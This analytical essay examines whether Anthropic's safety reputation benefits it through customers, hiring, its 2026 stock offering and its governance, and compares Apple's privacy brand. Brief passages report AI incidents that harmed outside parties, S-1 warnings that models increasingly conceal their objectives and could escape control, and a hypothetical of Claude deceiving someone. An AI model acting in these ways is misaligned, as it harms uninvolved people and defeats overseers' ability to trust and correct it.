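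Research on other industries suggests that a good reputation can either reduce or increase the damage from a failure. In *Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity*, Dawar and Pillutla (2000) found in a survey and two experiments that consumers interpreted a company's response to a crisis according to what they already expected from the company. An ambiguous response did less damage to a company with a good name. Rhee and Haunschild (2006) found the opposite effect in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, a study of American car recalls from 1975 to 1999. Carmakers with better reputations for quality suffered larger market penalties for their recalls.

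These results can be reconciled, because a good reputation can make the loss of trust after an incident larger and still leave the company better off. Suppose a careful lab has a serious incident in 10% of years and a careless one in 40%. Customers think there is an 80% chance that one lab is careful and a 40% chance that another is. If both labs have an incident, customers should lower the first estimate to 50% and the second to about 14%. The first lab loses 30 points and the second about 26, but customers still trust the first much more.

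The type of failure also matters. Janney and Gove (2011), in *Reputation and Corporate Social Responsibility Aberrations, Trends, and Hypocrisy*, studied companies caught manipulating the dates of stock options to enrich executives. A general reputation for social responsibility softened investors' reactions, but companies known specifically for good governance, the area in which they had failed, did worse. By that logic, Anthropic's safety brand should soften the reaction to an outage but worsen the reaction if Claude deceives someone. Consistent with this, the company's S-1 warns investors about perceived safety lapses.

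For *When Good Brands Do Bad* (2004), Aaker, Fournier and Brasel set up an online photo service with either a sincere or an exciting personality, then had it lose some customers' photos and apologise. Customers' relationships with the sincere brand suffered lasting damage, while those with the exciting brand largely recovered. Anthropic has a sincere brand and Grok an exciting one, which may help to explain why Grok's scandals have done so little to stop SpaceXAI's growth.

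Ramp's data show no sign of a special penalty for Anthropic, which gained more customers than OpenAI after the disclosures. That doesn't refute the research, because OpenAI's incidents were worse and better known. The studies also mostly involve people who had reason to fear for themselves or their money, such as drivers of cars with faulty brakes. Anthropic's customers had less reason to worry, because the victims in Claude's incidents were a software maintainer, a police department and companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

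How the public learns of a failure may matter as much as the brand. *Stealing Thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found that people considered a company more credible when it revealed a crisis itself than when others did. Anthropic has usually revealed its own failures, including many cases that nobody outside would have found. It got little credit for this in Philadelphia, where the police complained that two months had passed before anyone told them, much as Albanese had complained about OpenAI.

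## Hiring and keeping researchers

A safety reputation could benefit a lab through hiring even if customers ignored it. Few people know how to train frontier models, and a lab that attracts them with its mission may hire better researchers, keep them longer or pay them less. Anthropic recruits and keeps staff unusually well, though safety may not be the main reason. Employees who join because they care about safety may also resign over it and tell the public why.

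### How many people come and go

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

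Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind in staff retention means little. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figures cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic still had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, so two points amount to about four people at most. Its 13-point lead over OpenAI is more meaningful.

The ratios of people moving between labs may exaggerate Anthropic's appeal, because SignalFire did not say whether it adjusted them for the labs' sizes. In late 2023 OpenAI had about 770 employees, roughly four times as many as Anthropic. If eight people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, an OpenAI employee was only about twice as likely to switch as an Anthropic employee.

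Later studies also rank Anthropic first, but their estimates of its lead differ. OODA Loop, quoting the Wall Street Journal, gives SignalFire's August 2025 ratio of engineers hired to engineers lost. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
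|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, 2025) | 2.68 | 2.18 | 2.07 | 1.17 |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired per one lost (Zeki) | 22 | 5.7 | 3 | About 2 |
| Annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | Not given | 27% |

Zeki's Google figures cover only DeepMind, and its DeepMind hiring ratio is for the third quarter of 2026, while the other ratios are for 2025. The two firms count different groups of staff, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 2.68 and 22.

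Both ratios favour fast-growing companies. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 employees and lose 10 of them. If one grows by 152%, it must hire 162 people, about 16 for each one it loses. If the other grows by 27%, it must hire 37, fewer than 4 for each one it loses.

Estimating departures as a share of a lab's starting staff corrects for growth. If the lab's staff grows at rate *g* and it hires *r* people for each one who leaves, that share is *g* / (*r* − 1). Zeki's figures give 1.52 / 21, or about 7%, for Anthropic and 0.97 / 4.7, or about 21%, for OpenAI. The estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. Still, it suggests that growth alone doesn't explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in keeping staff.

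### People who moved over safety

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is the clearest case. When he resigned, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", according to Fortune (2024). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. But Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Schulman left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines Lab, which puts much less emphasis on catastrophic risk.

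OpenAI was also driving safety researchers away. The Next Web lists three safety teams that OpenAI lost or disbanded between May 2024 and February 2026, including Leike's, to which it had pledged 20% of its computing power. Researchers who lose their team need another employer, and Anthropic had one of the largest safety research programmes. Anthropic's reputation presumably helped it recruit them, but some went elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led Leike's team, founded his own company, and OpenAI's safety lead Lilian Weng went to Thinking Machines.

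In 2025 Meta offered Anthropic's staff pay packages of up to $100 million. Amodei said that some of his employees had turned Meta down, and he refused to match its offers. Fortune (2025) reports his argument that an employee shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg happened to choose them.

Turning down $100 million suggests belief in the mission, but the account comes from Amodei, who had an incentive to tell it, and nobody has published how many people received or accepted offers. Staying could also be lucrative. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025 and about $1.5 trillion at its stock offering, so $5 million of its stock would have grown to about $120 million, ignoring dilution. Employees couldn't have known that in 2025, but many probably expected a large rise.

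### Other reasons to choose Anthropic

SignalFire's 2025 report credited Anthropic's success to the company's autonomy, flexible working and popularity with developers, and did not mention safety in explaining it. The report also noted that people naturally move from an older, larger lab to "the hot new startup".

Two months later, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) called the mission the company's strongest attraction. The article, written with Nick Lewis, one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting, reported that 88% of candidates accepted Anthropic's offers for technical jobs and 95% for sales and related jobs. But Anthropic interviews every candidate about its culture and rejects even excellent candidates who don't share its values. This removes many of those most likely to decline an offer, so the acceptance rates would be high even if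 most of the labour market were indifferent to the mission.

Recent departures from DeepMind also suggest that safety is only part of the explanation. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which has no comparable safety brand. Five current and former employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures that were unrelated to safety: cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before either company went public.

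Researchers also consider the quality of the research when choosing an employer. DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing papers and assigned more of its staff to Gemini, which disappointed people who had joined for open-ended science. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Researchers often want to work with particular people, so one famous recruit can attract others who have no strong views about the employer.

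Location helps explain some moves. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so an employee can switch without moving house. But this makes moves easier in both directions, so it can't explain why more people go to Anthropic. Location matters more for DeepMind, which is based in London. In 2022–23 it made almost half of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 competition had reduced its share to 18.6%.

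Companies can keep engineers without a safety brand. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in retaining engineers. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and young for a reliable comparison.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

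Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Anthropic had already dropped its best-known commitment, a promise to pause, but its reputation had survived, at least with Coxon.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after only four months, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic stock vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), which makes it hard to believe he was promoting the company. He still owned stock in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI just as harshly.

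Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that Anthropic's staff were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify going faster.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his personal estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from current models low, which most headlines omitted.

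Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people within a day, weeks before Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors. An ordinary company might have told Hubinger to keep quiet, but that would have been difficult for Anthropic because it recruits people like him partly by promising candour. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made this point in a parody stock-market filing, which warned that employees might leave if the company stopped letting them "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday."

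Others had left before Coxon. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February with a letter saying "the world is in peril". Joe Benton left the safety team in late August to join METR, the independent evaluator. Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many former colleagues were "terrified" of what they were building. Benton thought competition pushed every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had been partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

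### Robinson's departure from OpenAI

OpenAI relies less on a safety brand, but it lost a similar employee, David Robinson, a month after Coxon resigned. Robinson had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

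Robinson's criticism was more specific than Coxon's. He objected to OpenAI's established practice of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this practice "guarantees periodic failures". He had spent three and a half years at the company, which made him one of its longest-serving employees. A buyer would learn more about present conduct from Robinson's resignation than from Coxon's.

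Coxon's departure nevertheless caused more public alarm. Anthropic's brand may have contributed, since criticism of a safety company is more surprising, but Coxon also warned of human extinction, and a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Robinson's resignation shows that a lab can't avoid this kind of criticism just by having a weaker safety brand. Any lab that employs people to think about catastrophic risks may face public criticism from them when they leave.

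### Whether staff can hold a lab to its claims

The largest public statement by lab employees put little pressure on their employers. "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

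Anthropic's 533 signatories equalled almost a quarter of its staff in late 2025, though the company had grown since. This suggests that it attracts people who worry about the pace of AI. But signing required little sacrifice. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Amodei signed too and that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording.

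During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees took a risk by signing an open letter that urged their own employers to refuse the military's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, then strengthened its wording on surveillance within days. Pressure from staff and public criticism may have contributed to that change.

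In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to leave frontier AI labs. He argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with their employers' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also had jobs to fill at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

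Bengio conceded that people inside the labs have information and resources that outsiders lack. If the most worried employees all left, as he advised, those who remained might object less often. But an employee who would never leave has little power to make the company listen. Benton's move to METR is a partial solution, because an evaluator can use knowledge gained inside a lab to examine it from outside.

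Researchers who credibly threaten to leave can give a lab a financial reason to keep its promises. Suppose a safety reputation lets Anthropic hire a researcher for $200,000 a year less than a rival would have to pay, and losing that researcher would cost $2 million in delayed work and recruitment. Anthropic saves money only if the chance that its conduct drives the researcher away is below 10% a year. If a broken promise raised that chance to 15%, Anthropic would have an expected net loss of $100,000 a year.

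A rising share price weakens the threat of resignation, because employees with valuable unvested shares lose more by leaving. Coxon gave up a few months' worth of shares, while a colleague who had joined two years earlier might have given up a fortune. Wealth from vested shares has the opposite effect, since it lets people leave without worrying about their next salary.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether safety-minded staff can influence a lab's decisions. In February, Anthropic's safety-minded staff did not stop it from dropping its promise to pause. Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI four days after Coxon resigned. The timing suggests that the resignation mattered, but Amodei may have been preparing the essay before Coxon left, and Anthropic had already announced safety changes on August 31, after that summer's break-ins.

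### How to measure what safety saves

The most useful evidence would come from candidates who had offers from Anthropic and a rival lab at the same time. Suppose both labs offer $1 million a year, and 70% of candidates choose Anthropic. If only 50% of similar candidates choose Anthropic when it cuts its offer to $850,000, the typical candidate values everything that sets Anthropic apart at $150,000 a year. Anyone analyzing these choices would have to value the stock in each offer at what candidates expected it to be worth at the time, since the later rise in Anthropic's share price would distort the comparison.

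That $150,000 would still include the appeal of Anthropic's colleagues and research. Isolating the effect of safety requires a moment when Anthropic's reputation for safety changed and little else did. February 2026 is a poor choice because Anthropic weakened its safety policy and defied the Pentagon in the same week. September, when Coxon resigned, is better, though the stock offering came soon after. If candidates who cared most about safety began asking for more pay after he left, and other candidates didn't, the increase would be a reasonable estimate of how much the reputation had been saving Anthropic on pay.

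Anthropic would need to identify those candidates by something other than its culture interview, since applicants know which answers the company wants. Their earlier research or donations would be harder to fake. Former employees give more reliable reasons for leaving when an outside researcher asks some time after they have gone, because they have less need to please a former manager. Zeki could help by publishing Anthropic's departures by month, because its ratio of 22 hires per departure covers 2025 and can't show whether more people left after the events of 2026.

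## Investors and Anthropic's stock offering

Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after several years in which only private investors could value the company. Investors' valuations offer another test of its safety brand. If they expect the brand to make sales last longer or regulators friendlier, they should pay more per dollar of revenue for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

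### Valuations beside revenue

Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Its revenue grew faster, so its valuation fell as a multiple of revenue.

| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Its annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue | Same ratio for OpenAI at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1 billion | 62 | 55 |
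| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 | 38 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | 36 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 | |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 | |

The ratios for March 2025 use revenue from the end of 2024 for both companies. OpenAI's three ratios use valuations of $300 billion, $500 billion and $852 billion, and annualised revenue of about $5.5 billion, $13 billion and $24 billion. Anthropic's last two revenue figures are four times its quarterly revenue, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, took from an amended S-1.

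In March 2025 investors paid slightly more for Anthropic's revenue than for OpenAI's, valuing Anthropic at 62 times revenue and OpenAI at 55. They paid about the same for both that autumn, and roughly a quarter less for Anthropic's by early 2026. Investors normally pay more for a company that is growing faster, so the early premium doesn't have to reflect safety. During 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about ninefold and OpenAI's less than fourfold. The March valuations were about 7 times end-of-2025 revenue for Anthropic and 15 times for OpenAI. Investors couldn't have known those figures in March, but expecting even modestly faster growth from Anthropic would explain the premium.

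By early 2026 Anthropic was still growing faster than OpenAI, yet investors were paying less for each dollar of its revenue. They may have valued OpenAI's enormous consumer audience, or doubted that programmers would stay with Claude. The lower valuation would also fit Dubach's view that safety is a constraint on Anthropic. If investors were paying a premium for safety, something else outweighed it.

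However, this method can't detect the brand's whole value. If the brand won customers, their payments are already part of revenue, so dividing by revenue removes them. The ratios can only show whether investors paid for safety on top of any sales it produced.

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it had a binding commitment to pause and $380 billion when it dropped the commitment. The blogger doesn't claim that one caused the other, but they could be connected, because keeping such a promise puts more of investors' money at risk as a company's valuation grows. A pause that destroyed a tenth of Anthropic's value would have cost investors $400 million at the first valuation and $38 billion at the second.

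### Safety in the S-1

Anthropic had confidentially filed its S-1 by June 1, ahead of OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026). It made the filing public on October 26. In the passage most relevant to its safety brand, Anthropic told investors that, to the extent "enterprises are attracted" by its "safety-focused positioning", losing that reputation would hurt sales.

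Outside its prospectus, Anthropic and its executives have said outright that safety sells. In the prospectus, where investors can sue over a false statement, the company did not claim that safety attracts enterprises. It may lack the evidence, but lawyers word most risk warnings this way, so the wording alone is a weak reason to think so.

In the S-1, Anthropic also warned that its safety precautions could slow improvements in its models, that the regulation it advocates could slow its growth, and that it could face "political backlash", the risk highlighted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It did not quantify the benefit of its safety brand or any of these costs, so investors could not tell from the warnings whether the brand was worth having.

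Risk warnings fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count. Several concern Anthropic's ability to keep its own promises. Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, and Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Its models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." Anthropic also lists damage to Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk. Its brand depends heavily on his essays and interviews, so it could suffer quickly if people stopped believing him.

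Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Investors can believe this warning and still buy Anthropic's stock, so it should affect the share price less than one might expect. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone. Switching from Anthropic to a supermarket chain would not help if that happened, because both stocks would be worthless. The investor's choice matters only in the other 80% of cases, and in many of those Anthropic may do very well.

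A catastrophe short of extinction is a more ordinary investment risk, because it could bankrupt Anthropic while leaving other companies, such as a supermarket chain, unharmed. Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders therefore have a financial reason to want precautions against such an accident, whether or not they care about extinction.

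Rijo reports that a week after the first filing, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Under the policy, such progress brings extra safety rules. This is another warning that also promotes the company, because investors can read it as a sign that Anthropic may soon produce better models faster.

### What critics made of it

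Mowshowitz thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. In his reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as a routine problem. He also concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI, because it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. Both points are in tension with Amodei's essays.

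Five weeks later, when the stock was already on the market, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run. The delay was much smaller than the industry-wide slowdown Amodei wanted, so it doesn't strictly contradict the filing. But people who bought shares relying on Mowshowitz's summary would have expected less restraint than Anthropic showed. If Anthropic played down its willingness to sacrifice revenue, it presumably thought that most investors would pay less for shares in a company willing to do so.

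Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had written very little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti noted that investors got the prospectus as a result of the railway manias, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. The filing focuses on investors because a prospectus is meant to inform people who are buying stock.

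The warnings also don't oblige Anthropic to do anything. It can tell investors that its models may escape its control and then release the next model on schedule without breaking a commitment. A shareholder who sued over an accident would probably find the risk disclosed in those 94 pages. The warnings are weak evidence of sincerity, because a careless lab with good lawyers would have published many of the same ones.

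### Who controls the company

The governance structure could matter more than the warnings, because it determines who can overrule a costly safety decision. Anthropic divided its stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
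| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

If Amodei withheld a profitable model and the share price halved, Anthropic's shareholders couldn't elect new directors to dismiss him, as they could at most companies. The trust chooses most of the board, and the founders can outvote everyone else on the remaining seats. The public bought only about 5% of the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may lawfully put the public's interests ahead of some profit.

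If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, the trustees could replace the directors they elect, and the new majority could stop the release. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The final decision might then rest with Anthropic's staff, many of whom care about safety and most of whom hold stock. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls both the trust and the board weak and open to investors' influence.

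The public benefit duty would not settle such a dispute, because Delaware law largely leaves directors to decide how to balance the competing interests. Only stockholders who own enough shares can sue them for getting that balance wrong, so being at risk from a dangerous model does not by itself give someone that right.

The structure therefore protects the founders' judgement, whether or not that judgement favours safety. It would have protected both the refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the decision to drop the pause promise from angry shareholders. Buyers of the stock have to trust the seven founders and, later, the trustees, who Mowshowitz expects to run the company once enough founders have left.

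Some investors objected to this before the sale. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause the offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He renewed his warning on November 2 and criticised the weakening of shareholders' rights, as Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reports. These demands partly conflict, because stronger rights would let a pension fund press Anthropic to be more careful but would also let other shareholders, who may be far more numerous, press it to hurry.

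Anthropic's spending commitments can limit its founders even where votes can't, because the company would owe the money even if it thought its next model was unsafe to sell. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, the payments would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of annualised third-quarter revenue.

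By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion, and the offering added about $79 billion. That would easily pay for a delay of several months. Anthropic could also afford a donation-matching programme, for which it recorded $2.0 billion in charges in the third quarter. Without those charges, its operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion.

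### The sale and the share price

The valuations discussed for Anthropic had fallen from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion and then $1 trillion before the company set a price range, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On November 10 Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Demand was so strong that eight days later Anthropic (2026) announced it was selling 980 million at $83. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

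| Date in November 2026 | Price per share | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 18: offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19: first day's close | Just over $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| 23–27: week's low | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| 27: close | About $92 | $1.7 trillion |
| 30: close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |

Strong demand for the stock does not show that buyers wanted a careful lab. Parekh reports that companies in the AI chip business planned to buy $26 billion of it, about 40% of the offering as first planned. These companies profit when Anthropic buys more computing, so a long pause would hurt both their sales and their investment. SpaceX set the previous record in June, when it raised $75 billion. It owns the maker of Grok, whose poor safety record had not kept investors away, though many of them presumably bought the stock for the rocket business.

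In September, Jacob Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, but these warnings had no clear effect on Anthropic's valuation. The offer price was 55% above May's valuation, while quarterly revenue had grown 47% between the second and third quarters, so investors paid slightly more for each dollar of revenue after the warnings than before them. The fall in the valuations being discussed could be a sign that the warnings did harm, but Anthropic's growth was also slowing that autumn and investors were growing nervous about AI in general. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day the stock began trading.

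The stock then fell below its offer price while other AI shares were rising. In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) considered the company's governance and the supply of shares as possible reasons. If governance was the reason, investors valued the stock less because of the arrangements that protect Anthropic's safety decisions. But the supply of shares could explain the fall on its own, and a few days of trading are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

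Daily prices help show how investors reacted to the delay announced on November 30. The shares opened 7% higher that day and closed up 15.9%, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). But they had already gained more than 10% in the previous session, before the announcement. The shares rose $32.60 from the week's low to Monday's close, and about $18 of that came before anyone outside Anthropic was supposed to know about the delay. The encryption rumours could explain some of the rest.

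The price rules out a large penalty for the delay. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, and a year's delay would be a better test of their patience.

By December 2 the shares had risen 34% in a week (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*). The offering was nearly finished, though the managing banks had until about December 18 to buy up to 147 million more shares. When the lock-up agreements that temporarily stop insiders from selling expire, employees and early investors may sell heavily just to diversify their wealth. A fall in the price then would be weak evidence of how investors view safety. OpenAI plans to list its stock in 2027, according to Stan. After that, analysts will be able to watch how both companies' shares move on the day one of them announces a pause or an accident.

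## Apple's privacy brand as an earlier test

Apple has promoted privacy for more than a decade, much longer than any AI lab has promoted safety. In that time it fought the FBI, imposed a rule that Meta expected to cost it billions of dollars, and broke its promises in several ways. Its record is the closest evidence we have on whether a technology company gains customers by promising restraint.

### From the FBI to the tracking prompt

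After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used. A court ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode without limit. Apple had already handed over the data it held, but it refused to write the software. Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called the tool "too dangerous to create", because anyone who obtained it could unlock any iPhone in their possession.

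The refusal was risky. In a Pew Research Center survey that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott. But the FBI bought an unlocking tool from someone else and dropped the case before a court could rule, according to National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026), so Apple did not suffer for refusing.

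Apple made privacy a theme of its advertising in 2019. A billboard at that January's CES technology show in Las Vegas read "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone", and a television campaign followed in March. Apple also designed features to work on the phone itself. For example, unlocking an iPhone with face recognition doesn't send an image of the owner's face to Apple's servers.

App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced in April 2021, affected other companies far more. It made each app ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user taps "Ask App Not to Track", the app can't read the iPhone's advertising identifier, a number that apps can use to recognise the device. Suppose someone sees an Instagram ad for a tent and later buys the tent in a camping shop's app. If both apps can read the identifier, Instagram's owner, Meta,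 can match the purchase to the ad, show the shop that the ad worked, and look for similar customers.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* reports that about 80% to 85% of users refused to be tracked. Researchers in Frankfurt estimated that the share of American Apple users advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%, according to 9to5Mac.

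### Who lost and who gained

Meta told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost it "on the order of $10 billion" that year (Carpenter, 2022, *Meta’s brutal earnings report helps explain its metaverse shift*), or about 9% of its 2021 advertising revenue. Meta was also losing users and spending heavily on virtual reality, so it had a reason to blame Apple for a bad year, but independent research confirms that the harm was real. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that online shops that relied heavily on Meta's ads lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to shops that relied on them less, and that small shops were hurt most.

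Much of the advertising money moved to Google, which can still follow people across its own search engine, maps and videos. MediaPost wrote in 2022 that Apple had also more than tripled its market share since introducing the prompt. Its advertising business still made only about $4 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report that August, or 1% of Apple's revenue. Even if the prompt had created that whole business, it would have mattered much less to Apple than a slight rise in iPhone sales.

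Apple could also gain from Google's advertising. Testimony in the US government's antitrust case against Google revealed that Google paid Apple 36% of the revenue it earned from searches in Safari, the iPhone's browser. If advertisers moved $1 billion of spending from Instagram to ads on those searches, Apple would receive $360 million.

The rule didn't drive app developers away, which would have hurt Apple. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023) found in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* that the number of apps in Apple's store soon recovered from an initial dip. Apple kept its promise to its customers mostly at other companies' expense.

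### Whether privacy sold phones

Studies usually find that people will pay only small sums for privacy. Schneier's *Trying to Value Online Privacy* quotes research by the economists Scott Savage and Donald Waldman, who estimated that a typical smartphone user would make a one-time payment of $4.05 per app to hide a contact list, $1.75 to hide the phone's identification number and $1.19 to hide their location. The identification number is closest to what Apple's prompt protects. Users in the study had 23 apps on average, so hiding the number from all of them would be worth about $40. The average iPhone costs several hundred dollars more than the average Android phone, but privacy worth $40 could still sway someone who already found the two about equally attractive.

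People may pay more for privacy when they can compare products directly. *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy* describes an experiment in which a quarter of participants said they would pay $1.50 extra for whichever of several similar apps asked for the fewest permissions. This may be why Apple compares Safari's privacy protections with those of Google's Chrome, feature by feature. But people may not actually pay what they say they would, and phone buyers have much besides privacy to compare.

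The tracking prompt is better evidence of the gap between concern and behaviour. Before 2021, iPhone users could limit ad tracking, but they had to find the setting, and nearly three-quarters of American users remained trackable. Once the prompt let users refuse with a single tap, most did. They evidently wanted the protection, but not enough to search a menu for it, so it is doubtful that many had bought an expensive phone to get it.

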